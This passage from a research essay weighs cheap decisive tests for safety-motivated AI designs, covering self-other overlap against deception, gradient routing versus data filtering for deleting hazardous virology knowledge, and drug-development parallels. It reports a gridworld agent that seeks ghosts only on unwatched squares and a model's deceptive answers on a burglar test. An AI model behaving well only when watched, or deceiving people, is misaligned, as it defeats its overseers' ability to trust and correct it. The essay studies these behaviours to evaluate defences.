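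| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The matched control shows that nearly all of the middle model's 18-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from the weighting rather than the overlap loss. The overlap loss did contribute something in the other two models, but greater similarity between the representations did not explain the gains. In the middle model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance between the representations by 33 per cent, and the overlap loss increased that reduction only to 37 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model. They tested consistent judgement rather than deception, so the burglar result could still be due to overlap.

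## Gradient routing

Gradient routing confines a capability to one part of a network so that developers can delete that part after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Routing* (2024), partly as a way to remove dangerous knowledge. A model that has learned about viruses can help a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon. Training it to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, where an attacker can still get at it. Researchers who build readable networks hope to find such knowledge by inspection, whereas developers using gradient routing choose its location before training starts.

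### How the method works

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, the change to weight $w_j$ after example $x$ is

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta \, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_j}$$

Here $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the example is allowed to change the weight and 0 otherwise. The mask affects only learning, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

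Suppose a network has two blocks of weights, A, which the developers will keep, and B, which they will delete. The network has to learn one fact from ordinary text and another from virology text. Each block has one weight for each fact. The network's answer for a fact is the sum of that fact's two weights, and the right answer is 1. All weights start at 0, and each weight that an example can change moves by half of the remaining error. Two ordinary examples, masked so that they change only A, bring A's weight for the ordinary fact to 0.5 and then 0.75. The table shows the weights for the virology fact. The third virology example has no label, so it changes both blocks.

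| Virology example | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, labelled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second, labelled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Third, unlabelled | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| After deleting B | 0.125 | none | 0.125 |

The deletion removes most of the virology fact and leaves the ordinary one as it was.

### Absorption and data filtering

Anyone who can label virology text in order to route it could also leave it out of the training data. Gradient routing should be compared with this kind of data filtering, because filtering is simpler and a model can't leak what it never learned. If the labels are complete, gradient routing adds little for a developer who wants a single safe model.

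The case for routing therefore depends on labels being incomplete. In the example, a filter would discard the two labelled texts and train block A on the third, which would bring A's weight to 0.5 instead of 0.125. With routing, B had already learned most of the fact before the unlabelled text was used, so that text changed A only slightly. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and it is the main assumption behind the method. The labelled examples create features in the removable part, and those features also help with related unlabelled text, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

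The example makes absorption look easier than it is, because all three texts teach the same fact and the labelled ones come first. If the unlabelled text had come first, A would have reached 0.5, as it does with filtering. In a real network, unlabelled documents may also teach things that the labelled ones do not.

Labels are usually incomplete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it discards more than 8 per cent of the training data. A more lenient threshold would keep more useful text but let more hazardous text through.

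### The tests of 2024

Cloud and colleagues began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws it. Theirs compressed MNIST digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, then trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from the last 16 alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for 5 to 9 and 0.32 for 0 to 4, which it could hardly draw. Without routing, both errors were 0.13. Equal errors with routing would have been a reason to stop, since a method that cannot separate two groups of digits is unlikely to separate virology from the rest of biology.

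The split also needed a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small, which complicates the result. An autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9, with a similar penalty and no routing, had errors of 0.11 and 0.27. Filtering the data this way did almost as well as routing, as expected when every image has a label. Without the penalty, the filtered network redrew the digits it had never seen as accurately as the digits it was trained on.

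The first real test of absorption in language models used models with 28 million weights, trained on 400,000 children's stories. Cloud and colleagues wanted to remove the models' ability to write about trees and forests, which featured in a fifth of the stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed words typical of the labelled forest stories to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They also varied how many of the forest stories were labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as ordinary stories. When labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering withstood retraining best. The project should have ended if routing had done no better than filtering with, say, half of the labels missing.

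Cloud and colleagues ran two useful controls. Deleting the extra neurons from a model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the routing mattered. The second control was DEMix, which has separate modules for forest stories and other stories and uses only one for each prediction. The forest module cannot help with unlabelled stories, so absorption should not occur, and DEMix did fail unless every forest story was labelled. However, Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain these results, so the results are weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would have been.

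The routed models also got worse at ordinary stories, and more so when more stories were labelled. One produced the sentence "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy." A general loss of ability also makes a model worse at forest stories, so a fair comparison has to hold general ability equal.

The third test used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent was supposed to reach a diamond on a grid of 25 squares that also contained a ghost. The trainers could see whether it had reached the diamond or the ghost in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts on watched squares but go to ghosts on unwatched squares when they were nearer than the diamond. This resembles a feared failure in which a model behaves well only when it expects a test.

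Cloud and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for reaching either object, routed the labelled episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module, and switched off the ghost module afterwards. With 5 per cent of squares watched, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30 per cent watched. If the agent had still gone to unwatched ghosts, that would have been evidence against the method. The method depends on the agent still behaving sensibly with half of its modules switched off, and a more complicated agent may not.

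The most compute-intensive test used a model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and then deleted the chosen neurons. At first this raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They then retrained the model briefly on web text and afterwards on two virology documents, which left the loss 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on virology text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation barely changed the virology figure (0.17), so the method had removed more than the words themselves. If that figure had fallen to the level of web text, the labels would have been too narrow to be useful. The test didn't include a model trained on filtered data, so it cannot show that routing works better than filtering.

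### Comparison with filtering on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues changed the method in two ways. The original blocks the error signal as it travels back through the network, which disturbs learning elsewhere and still lets labelled text change some weights that will be kept. The new version computes the gradient for labelled text normally, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the removable part. It also switches off the removable part for some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

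They first trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They mislabelled some of the Spanish text on purpose and measured how much of it the remaining weights had learned:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{Spanish tokens without a label}}$$

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model with 64 million weights learned only as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. The leakage was therefore about 0.007, whereas for filtering it is 1 by definition. Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

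They also checked absorption directly by measuring which weights unlabelled text would change most. Spanish text mainly changed the removable part, as predicted, but the other weights responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, which fits the explanation less well. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

The harder test was to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. It used no added labelling errors, because the topic labels already missed the biology in articles about other subjects. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less training an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. A higher figure means worse performance, which is the aim for biology but not for other subjects.

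| Topic | Biology filter | Strict filter | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Related sciences | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

After routing, the model had about as much knowledge of biology as an ordinary model after 1 per cent of its training, compared with 4 or 5 per cent after filtering. The filters' figures for other topics are negative because the filters replaced the discarded articles with more text on those topics. The biology filter reduced performance on related sciences far less than routing did, so a developer could reasonably prefer it. Shilov and colleagues reply that routing removed more biology at any given level of performance on those sciences.

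The original version of gradient routing did badly here. Its losses at the end of training were roughly those of the model with the biology filter a fifth of the way through training. A kill experiment on Wikipedia would rightly have ended work on that version, but abandoning the whole idea would have been a mistake.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology to see how quickly it relearned the subject. A model treated with RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after training, caught up with an unfiltered model in 50 steps. The model trained with the biology filter took 325 steps, and those trained with the strict filter and gradient routing took 350. Because the routed model was slightly worse in general, they repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match it. The routed model then resisted retraining about as well as the biology-filtered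 model, although it relearned some of the biology faster at first. Resistance to retraining is therefore a reason to choose routing over RMU, but not over filtering.

### Larger models and stronger baselines in 2026

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents GRAM, a version of the method developed at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic that gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. A developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Even without absorption, one training run with four modules gives sixteen combinations, while filtering needs a separate run for each.

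Roland and colleagues scored ability as the share of an unfiltered model's training that would give the same loss, so a score of 1 means that no ability is missing. With complete labels, GRAM and a simpler method both closely matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The simpler method trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with each other when several were switched on together.

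The methods differed most when half of the labels were missing. In models with 400 million weights, ability in the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. General ability was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering. Another experiment on small story models supports the idea that masking is responsible for the lower ability in removed topics. When labelled text could always change the shared weights, ability in those topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and ability measured after retraining on them rose from 0.78 to 0.97.

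Filtering has improved too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, removing documents made learning medicine about 30 times less efficient, while removing tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. Random labelling errors weakened the filter considerably. Lowering the threshold discards more text, which can make up for a poor classifier but somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. compared routing only with removing whole documents or datasets, so routing's advantage with missing labels might shrink against a strict token filter.

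*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar design that separates knowledge by its source. Its models averaged 56.0 per cent on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5 per cent for a standard transformer.

### What remains untested

The largest model used to compare gradient routing with filtering when labels were missing had 400 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have. The 5-billion-weight result assumes complete labels and comes from a single run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody knows yet whether the separation survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Most of the results measure how well a model predicts text, which may not show whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

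Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so every kind of virology paper still had some labelled examples. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary. A good next kill experiment would hide every label for one family of viruses and compare GRAM with a strict token filter that has the same gaps. Three runs of each at 400 million weights would probably cost a few hundred dollars. If GRAM removed no more knowledge of the hidden family than the filter did, absorption would not make up for the gaps that matter most, and developers who need only one safe model should choose filtering.

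Some dangerous capabilities may also be entangled with useful ones. A network can sometimes build a missing ability from what it learned elsewhere, as the autoencoder did on a small scale when it redrew digits it had never seen. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could in principle remove a narrower piece of knowledge than filtering can, and so do less harm to the rest. In the Wikipedia experiment, though, the model lost more than a third of its effective training in the related sciences when routing was used to remove biology. Roland and colleagues accept that if two capabilities overlap enough, no method may be able to separate them.

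## Early stopping in drug development

Unlike researchers working on gradient routing, drug companies can compare early tests with final results to judge whether stopping early is worthwhile. They have taken thousands of candidates through small tests and then through large trials in patients.

### Why late failures cost most

A candidate drug that looks promising in cells and animals goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, usually in healthy volunteers. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients, often about 200, to find the right dose and see whether it works. Phase 3 tests again whether the drug works, in much larger groups, and regulators normally want two successful trials.

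*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) reports that drug development takes about 14 years, including six and a half for the three phases of clinical trials. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* estimates that 13.8 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved, and cites earlier estimates of about 10 per cent. Most drugs that fail in phase 2 or 3 fail because they don't work well enough, and about half as many fail because of safety problems.

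*The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) bases its calculations on a cost of about $40 million for a phase 2 study and about $163 million for a phase 3 study. On these figures, a drug that fails in phase 3 has used about five times as much trial money as one that fails in phase 2. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* estimates that about three-quarters of spending on drug research and development goes to candidates that fail.

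### Eli Lilly's Chorus unit

In the early 2000s the drug company Eli Lilly set up a small unit called Chorus to find out quickly which drug candidates deserved a large trial. Chorus took each candidate as far as proof of concept, meaning evidence from small trials in people that the drug probably works and has no obvious serious side effects. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008), which Chorus's designer Neil Bodick co-wrote, calls this approach "truth-seeking" and contrasts it with the "success-seeking" of ordinary development teams.

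The difference was mostly in what Chorus left out. According to Longman in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, an ordinary Lilly team assumed its drug would work, so it solved the manufacturing problems while the first trials were still running. This saves time if the drug works but wastes money if it doesn't. Chorus assumed that a new candidate had a 10 per cent chance of reaching the market, and postponed any work that wouldn't help revise that figure. A good result had to raise the chance to at least 25 per cent. Nobody at Chorus followed a drug into later development, so the staff had less reason to want it to pass.

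Chorus's first success was a painkiller. It gave 35 healthy volunteers a liquid version every half hour for six hours, rather than developing a slow-release tablet. It applied a mildly painful stimulus and measured how far the soreness spread. The drug worked as well as gabapentin, an established medicine, and clearly better than a placebo. Proof of concept cost $3.2 million and took 29 months, compared with an average of 40 months at Lilly.

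Chorus also ended a project that should have stopped earlier. Lilly had begun work on an antipsychotic in 2001, and three years later brain scans showed that hardly any of it reached the brain. The team argued that a tiny amount might be enough and carried on. In 2006 managers handed the drug to Chorus, which showed within seven months that it had no benefit. The brain scans could have served as a kill experiment, but the team had no kill rule, so it could explain the result away.

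By the end of 2007, Chorus had finished with seven candidates, recommending four and stopping three. According to Harvard Business Review, it cost less than a third as much as the standard process and was almost twice as fast. Owens and colleagues (2015) studied a longer period. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that in their study, 54 per cent of Chorus's candidates succeeded in phase 2, compared with 29 per cent of Lilly's other candidates, and Chorus was 3 to 10 times as productive.

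### Problems with the comparison

For drugs that succeed, the time saved is smaller than it looks. Michael Clayman, who ran Chorus, expected Lilly to need another 6 to 12 months to do the postponed work before a successful drug could enter its main trials. That would use up most or all of the painkiller's 11-month lead. Drugs that fail never need the postponed work, so Lilly keeps the savings on them.

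Chorus's drug candidates also differed from Lilly's others. The first four were drugs Lilly had already shelved. Chorus was unsuited to hard-to-manufacture drugs and to diseases such as heart failure, where promising early measurements are often misleading. These exclusions probably helped its success rate. But Lilly intended Chorus for drugs with less proven biological targets, which should have failed more often. Because drugs weren't randomly assigned to Chorus, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

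The 54 per cent is also an ambiguous measure of a test's quality, because more drugs pass phase 2 if the candidates are better or if the test is easier. A test that passed every drug would have a success rate of 100 per cent. Only later results for the drugs that passed can distinguish the two explanations. When Longman wrote about Chorus in 2007, Lilly had not yet submitted any Chorus drugs for approval, and the probabilities Chorus assigned to them came from its managers' judgement.

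Roche tried an approach similar to Chorus in the late 1990s and gave it up, and Wyeth studied Chorus and decided against copying it. Chorus is therefore good evidence that a small, independent team can reach a negative answer cheaply, but weaker evidence that early stopping makes a whole company more productive.

### The Quick-Kill model and the price of false kills

*Torching the Haystack* makes the general case for early stopping with its Quick-Kill model, which uses cost and risk data from drug and biotechnology companies. In the model, stopping weak drugs quickly shortens the expected time to market, lowers the expected cost and raises productivity, because the company can spend the money on more promising molecules. This works only if the company can recognise weak drugs early and has better ones waiting.

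Burt and colleagues simulated what happens when early tests often reject good drugs. In their simulation, 100 drugs enter phase 2, and 25 of them work. They assumed that a typical phase 2 trial is so small that it misses half of the drugs that work, and that it passes 5 per cent of those that don't. That leaves 12.5 working drugs. Each has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of two phase 3 trials, so about 10 pass both. The table compares this with three other ways of running phase 2. They calculated profit by assuming that every successful drug earns $2.5 billion.

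| False kill rate in phase 2 | False pass rate in phase 2 | Drugs entering phase 3 | Working drugs that survive | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (typical) | 5% | 16.3 | 10.1 | $18.6 billion |
| 50% | 1% | 13.3 | 10.1 | $16.2 billion |
| 20% | 5% | 23.8 | 16.2 | $28.5 billion |
| 5% | 20% | 38.8 | 19.2 | $33.1 billion |

Making phase 2 stricter lowered profit, because the trials had to be larger and the company gained no extra drugs. The best policy was a larger trial with a lenient threshold. It more than doubled spending on each phase but almost doubled the number of working drugs that survived.

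The result depends on the share of candidates that work. When Burt and colleagues lowered that share from 25 to 10 per cent, the larger trials lost most of their advantage, and typical practice did better if each patient cost more. The simulation also assumes that a failed trial always ends a drug's development, although companies sometimes continue on weak evidence.

Burt and colleagues had to simulate false kills because companies hardly ever observe them. A useless drug that passes phase 2 usually fails in phase 3, and the company learns of its mistake, but a good drug that fails phase 2 isn't tested again. A company that looks only at its own records will therefore see many reasons to be stricter and few to be more lenient.

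### Predictive validity

Larger trials reduce errors due to chance, but they don't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues) defines predictive validity as the correlation, across many candidates, between a test's scores and the candidates' usefulness in patients. The correlation is 1 if the scores track usefulness perfectly and 0 if they don't track it at all. "Test" here includes anything used to decide which candidates continue, even a management meeting.

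They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can improve the choice of drugs more than testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that scores and usefulness both follow a bell curve, and that a company develops whichever of $n$ candidates scores highest. On average, the usefulness of the chosen drug is

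$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \, m_n$$

Here $\rho$ is the predictive validity and $m_n$ is the highest of $n$ random draws from the bell curve, on average. Usefulness is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates tested | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| Predictive validity 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |

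A company that tests 1,000 candidates with the weaker test gets a drug 1.62 standard deviations above average. Testing 10,000 raises this to 1.93, and improving the test instead raises it to 1.94. The highest score grows more slowly as the company adds candidates, whereas a better test improves the result by the same proportion however many candidates there are. A company with only ten candidates gains more from testing ten times as many than from improving the test.

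The history of antibiotics fits the theory. Around 1930, researchers tried a few hundred compounds on infected animals. In the late 1990s, companies tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and found fewer useful drugs. Scannell and colleagues suspect that the industry often traded predictive accuracy for volume in this way, because managers can easily count the compounds a test handles but can't easily measure how well it predicts.

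Predictive validity is hard to measure even with the industry's long record. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates, and companies learn the final outcome only for those that passed. Scannell and colleagues therefore recommend judging a test by indirect signs, such as whether it reproduces the relevant biology and gives the right answer for known drugs. One industry group, for example, proposes checking laboratory models of liver damage against drugs that harm the liver and safer drugs from the same classes.

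They also ask researchers to state a test's domain of validity, the range of cases in which its results can be trusted. For decades, cancer researchers screened drugs on fast-growing cells. The resulting drugs worked well against a few fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most others.

### A false pass: aticaprant

Aticaprant, a drug from Eli Lilly, blocks the kappa-opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells. Krystal and colleagues tested it in a US "fast-fail" trial, published in 2020. A fast-fail trial checks whether a drug changes the brain process it is supposed to change before anyone pays for large trials of its effect on symptoms.

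The patients had a mood or anxiety disorder with anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure. *The opioid system in depression* reports that 45 of them took 10 milligrams of the drug a day for eight weeks. The trial mainly tested whether the drug increased activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, while patients expected to win something. It did, and their anhedonia also improved more than with a placebo. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, which supports research on brain mechanisms shared by different diagnoses, cites the trial as an example of this approach.

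*Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* adds that aticaprant did not significantly reduce depression or anxiety in this trial. In a later phase 2 trial, it reduced depression by 0.36 standard deviations more than a placebo did in patients whose antidepressants had not helped enough. Johnson & Johnson, which had acquired the drug, then began a phase 3 programme of five studies. According to pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out*, the company listed aticaprant among products that might each earn $1 billion to $5 billion a year at their peak.

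Johnson & Johnson (2025) ended the aticaprant programme that March because the drug, though safe and well tolerated, did not work well enough in the patients it was meant for. Fierce Biotech's *J&J fails to ace Ventura, stopping phase 3 depression program* reports that navacaprant, a rival drug that blocks the same receptor, had failed a phase 3 trial two months earlier. That earlier failure makes bad luck a less likely explanation for aticaprant's. Navacaprant's maker, Neumora, had cited aticaprant's phase 2 results as evidence that navacaprant's failure was an anomaly. Aticaprant may still have other uses, and AdisInsight lists a phase 1 trial in schizophrenia from March 2026.

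The fast-fail trial's result may have been correct, since aticaprant probably does change how the brain responds to rewards. But the phase 3 programme depended on the assumption that this change would relieve depression, and the brain scans could not test that. Scans showing no change would have been a good reason to stop. A positive scan justified only the next test, and the depression scores from the same trial were already a mild warning. Johnson & Johnson did run that next test, a phase 2 trial, but it also gave a false pass, so the fast-fail design was only partly to blame.

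### Drugs that were nearly lost

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, blocks the abnormal protein that drives chronic myelogenous leukaemia, a blood cancer. Scannell and colleagues count it among the triumphs of cancer research. They note that imatinib and trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, both barely survived fights for support inside their institutions. Regulators approved trastuzumab in 1998 and imatinib in 2001, and the two drugs changed the direction of the field.

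Doubts about drugs aimed at cancer-causing genes were reasonable. By 2018, only about 5 per cent of Americans with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from them. A manager who rejected every proposal for such a drug would have been right about most of them, but would also have rejected imatinib. A low success rate for a family of ideas is therefore a poor reason to skip a cheap test of one of them.

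A company can abandon a good drug candidate because of problems with similar molecules. Lilly had stopped work on the painkiller that became Chorus's first success because another molecule from the same chemical class was toxic, and the developers assumed that the whole class would be. Lilly had also dropped a drug for neurological disorders because similar molecules affected patients' vision. Chorus ran several small trials of that drug, found no visual problems and saw signs of a benefit, and by 2008 the drug was in late phase 2 trials. Both reasons for stopping were wrong, though neither case shows that the drug eventually reached patients.

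In each case Lilly had rejected a drug because of results from related drugs, much as a reader of the 2018 ImageNet results might have given up on every brain-like learning rule. A small experiment testing for the supposed fault was enough to correct the mistake. Such corrections are probably rare, because someone has to take an interest in a project that has already been stopped.

### What does not carry over to AI

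Predictive validity is a correlation with a final outcome, but AI safety has no agreed final outcome. Before a phase 3 trial begins, the company chooses the measure that will determine whether the trial succeeds, such as a depression score. Researchers who propose a safer architecture might measure resistance to attack, readable circuits or honest answers, but they want to know whether the design will prevent harm in future systems, under conditions that nobody can yet reproduce.

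Researchers can at least measure how well a small test tracks a larger one. The four learning rules in the 2018 comparison ranked in the same order on MNIST as on ImageNet, and the correlation between the two sets of error rates is about 0.7. But MNIST also produced false passes, so a test can rank proposals correctly and still have a useless passing threshold. ImageNet accuracy is itself only an intermediate result, so a test that predicts it well may predict nothing about safety.

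AI also lacks a comparable record of finished projects. Scannell and colleagues draw on an analysis of about 10,000 drugs tested against some 1,400 diseases, with a known success or failure for each pairing. Few safety-motivated architectures have reached a finished product, so nobody knows whether 25, 10 or 1 per cent of such proposals work. The policy that Burt and colleagues found best depended on this success rate, as does the break-even point for any kill experiment.

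Copying their lenient threshold would be especially risky. It lets 15 useless drugs into phase 3 for every 100 candidates, which is acceptable because two large trials then stop nearly all of them. An AI safeguard that passes its early tests may not face a later trial of that quality before a company relies on it.

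## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Drug companies can check their early tests against thousands of finished projects, but AI researchers have no such record, so they have to draw their criteria for testing new designs from a few well-documented cases. The table compares the seven from machine learning. For self-other overlap, it lists tests that nobody appears to have published. The costs are rough estimates, and most leave out people's time.

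| Case | Claim | Load-bearing assumption | Decisive or missing test | Rough cost | Result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers modelled on biology | Attacks rarely fool them | Few adversarial examples exist | Attack built around the design | Small networks, days to weeks of expert work | Accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 1.7% (saturated neurons) and from 62% to 11% (multi-resolution) | Some protection against very small changes |
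| Capsule networks | They recognise objects from new angles and are easier to inspect | Routing assembles parts into wholes | Ordinary network with average pooling | Five runs plus tuning, about a week | 94.1% for the ordinary network, 79% for capsules | Routing's gain on overlapping digits |
| Brain-like learning rules | Networks can learn without copying forward weights into the feedback path | The feedback carries enough information | ImageNet instead of MNIST | 60 tuning trials per rule, plus full training | All the rules in the first test failed | Feedback that learns, which later matched backpropagation |
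| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | A slow planner guides a fast module | The two timescales cause the high scores | One ordinary transformer in place of both modules | About $150 a run | 35.7% for the transformer, 39.0% for the original | The outer loop |
| Readable language models | People can work out what the parts do | The readable part is the part the model uses | Circuits on new inputs and nonsense tasks | Little, once the search program exists | Many circuits failed on new inputs | Single weights that are easier to explain than in a dense model |
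| Self-other overlap | Less deception | Overlap itself causes the honesty | Unrelated prompt pairs, and Bob asking for the cheap object | A few dollars and about a day | None published | A large drop in deceptive answers on the burglar test |
| Gradient routing | Developers can delete dangerous knowledge even if labels are missing | Absorption | Comparison with data filtering, half the labels missing | A few hundred dollars | Remaining ability 0.60, against 0.85 with filtering | An advantage when labels are missing at random |

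Money was rarely the obstacle. Apart from the ImageNet comparison, a small academic group could have paid for every test in the table.

### Choosing what to test

A kill experiment should test the safety claim, because good general performance is weak evidence for it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's puzzle scores were real, but they could not have shown that an inspector would find the model's plan in the slow module. General performance is still worth measuring as a control, because a model that gets worse at everything will also seem to have lost its dangerous knowledge. Gradient routing made some models slightly worse at everything.

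The experiment should remove the mechanism credited with the result and leave the rest of the system unchanged. An ordinary transformer did nearly as well as the slow and fast modules, and uniform links usually did as well as learned routing in capsule networks. This kind of test can also support a proposal. When researchers let labelled text change every shared weight in a gradient-routed model, much of the benefit disappeared, as expected if the masking was responsible for it.

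A new design should be compared with the strongest ordinary method, but inventors tend to use whichever one is at hand. Capsule networks lost their advantage on new viewpoints once the baseline included a standard pooling step. The strongest baseline can also change during a project. Nobody has yet compared gradient routing with the newer token filters when labels are missing. A plan should therefore specify its baseline and when the team will look for a stronger one.

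### Making the result trustworthy

Tests designed for standard architectures can fail on unusual ones. Training had shrunk the gradients of the saturated networks, so every attack that followed the gradient failed, however long it ran. To fit a test to a mechanism, a tester can ask how the proposal might get its good score without doing what its inventors claim. For self-other overlap, one answer is that the model has learned to name the room with the valuable object regardless of what Bob wants, which the test where Bob asks for the plastic fork can check.

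Testers also need to check the test on a case with a known answer. Planted adversarial examples showed that most published evaluations of defences were too weak to find anything. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on Auto-Psych, a system of AI agents that invents psychological theories and tests them on people. The researchers first gave it artificial data generated from theories they had chosen, including the deliberately absurd theory that a sequence of coin flips looks more random the more heads it contains. Auto-Psych reliably found theories close to the hidden ones, so its later findings about real people deserve more trust. Testers must also check whether a test is too harsh. The first attack on the multi-resolution network exceeded its permitted limit, and planted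 examples would not have revealed that.

When a score improves, the problem may have moved somewhere the score doesn't measure, such as the weak activations in softmax linear units. Researchers can guard against this by deciding before the test where the problem is most likely to move, and checking there too. If the method is meant to delete knowledge, they can briefly retrain the model and measure how fast the knowledge returns. One method for removing biology knowledge after training failed this check because the model regained it within 50 steps of retraining.

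### Scale and scope

A test should include at least one step up in scale or difficulty. Feedback alignment nearly matched backpropagation on MNIST, but the gap was wider on CIFAR-10, which would have been an early sign that the method would fail on ImageNet. Methods can work worse or better at larger scale. Softmax linear units helped less in the largest language model, whereas gradient routing leaked less as models grew. Testing two sizes is enough to reveal a change, and a third helps show whether it continues.

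The plan should also state which line of work a failure would end. The 2018 ImageNet test, for instance, counted against fixed random feedback but not against feedback that learns. Otherwise, critics can dismiss a whole family of ideas because one member failed. Supporters, in turn, can answer each failure with another variant, so the plan should also limit the number of variants.

### Where the criteria conflict

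A larger test exposes more false passes, but at some point it takes too much time and computation to serve as an early test. Weight-sparse language models need so much computation that a single increase in scale may use as much as a whole project elsewhere. Even the ImageNet test had to use a shrunken network, which gave defenders a reason to doubt the result. Measuring the mechanism directly can avoid this problem, for example by measuring the angle between a learning rule's feedback and the true gradient.

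Adaptive testing is also hard to combine with a kill rule. A good attacker decides what to try next after seeing what failed, but the rule must be written before the data arrive. The plan can fix the attacker's time, the largest permitted change to the input and the accuracy at which the project stops, and let the attacker choose the method.

A strong baseline puts new ideas at a disadvantage because engineers have spent years improving the ordinary method, and equal tuning during the test does not make up for those years. This head start hardly affects a swap within the new system, which tests whether the mechanism does anything. Only the claim that the whole design is better needs the strongest baseline. A team could reasonably accept a new design that loses that comparison within a margin stated in advance, but not one that fails the swap.

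### Hindsight

Hindsight shaped both the choice of cases and the criteria. Each case is included because somebody ran an informative test or could easily have run one, and the right test is easy to name once the result is known. There are also more criteria (eight) than cases (seven), so the criteria can fit every case here and still fail on a new one.

The selection of cases probably makes harsh tests look better than they are. Most of the proposals lost part of their original claim, so a stricter test would usually have been right. The learning rules are the only case in which a family of ideas recovered after a bad result, and wrongly abandoned ideas rarely leave a record. A fairer check would apply the criteria to untested proposals and record the chosen test and expected result beforehand.

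### How far judgement can replace tests

A funder with fifty proposals cannot test them all and may instead ask experienced researchers which ones look promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how much such researchers agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. Each group of four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

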